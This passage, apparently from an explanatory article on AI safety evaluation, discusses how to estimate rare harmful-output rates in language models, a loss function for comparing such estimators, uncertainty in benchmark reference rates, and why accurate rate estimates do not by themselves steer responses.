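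The method suggests a way to avoid forecasting, because its levels apply to complete samples. For text, the sampler in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes edits to a finished response and accepts or rejects each one, favouring rare outcomes and correcting for this bias afterwards. A judge that reads finished responses can detect harm even in the last sentence. However, it has to give graded scores, because a safe-or-harmful label provides no intermediate levels.

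### Judging an estimate when the true rate is unknown

The usual measures of error work badly for rare events. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a method that always answers zero has a squared error of only 10^−10. A measure based on ratios treats the same answer as infinitely wrong, so one zero decides the whole comparison. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that avoids both problems. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

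loss = integral from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. In averages over many events, each loss is also weighted so that a tenfold error counts about the same however rare the event is. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes low estimates relative to high ones. An estimate ten times too low is penalized about as much as one ten times too high at α = 1.5, and almost five times as much at α = 2.

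With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, multilevel splitting beat the strongest earlier method on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. With α = 2, the earlier method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer might reasonably prefer that bias when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but perhaps not when allocating a limited auditing budget.

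Computing the loss still requires the true rate, so it can rank methods on a benchmark but can't measure the error of a new estimate. The benchmark's reference rates are themselves uncertain. They come from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and are each based on about 4.3 billion samples. An event with a rate of one in a billion occurs only about four times in that many samples, so its estimated rate has a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence and not as a safety certificate, because their approximate distribution may not match real activations, the random changes may be too few, and some sampled activations may not correspond to any actual text. For a real model, a developer could first test a method on a milder kind of harm that plain sampling can measure, though the method might still fail on rarer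 harm.

### A known harm rate does not steer a response

An accurate estimate of the harm rate isn't enough to predict which response will be harmful. In the example with 1,000 drafts, the high-scoring group contains all the harm, which makes it ideal for estimating the rate. But 99.9% of its responses are safe, so a steering method that avoided the whole group would change 1,000 responses to prevent one harmful one. To do better, the method would need a much more precise forecast later in the text. Conversely, a method can steer well with scores that rank prefixes correctly but give the wrong harm rate.

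Weighted ensemble sampling could still help check a steering method that extends one draft at a time, such as token reweighting or value-filtered decoding. The program would use the steered model instead of the base model and estimate how much harm remains. It should not group prefixes using the value predictor that does the steering. The remaining harm would come mostly from prefixes that this predictor wrongly rates as safe, and the program would group them with prefixes that really are safe.
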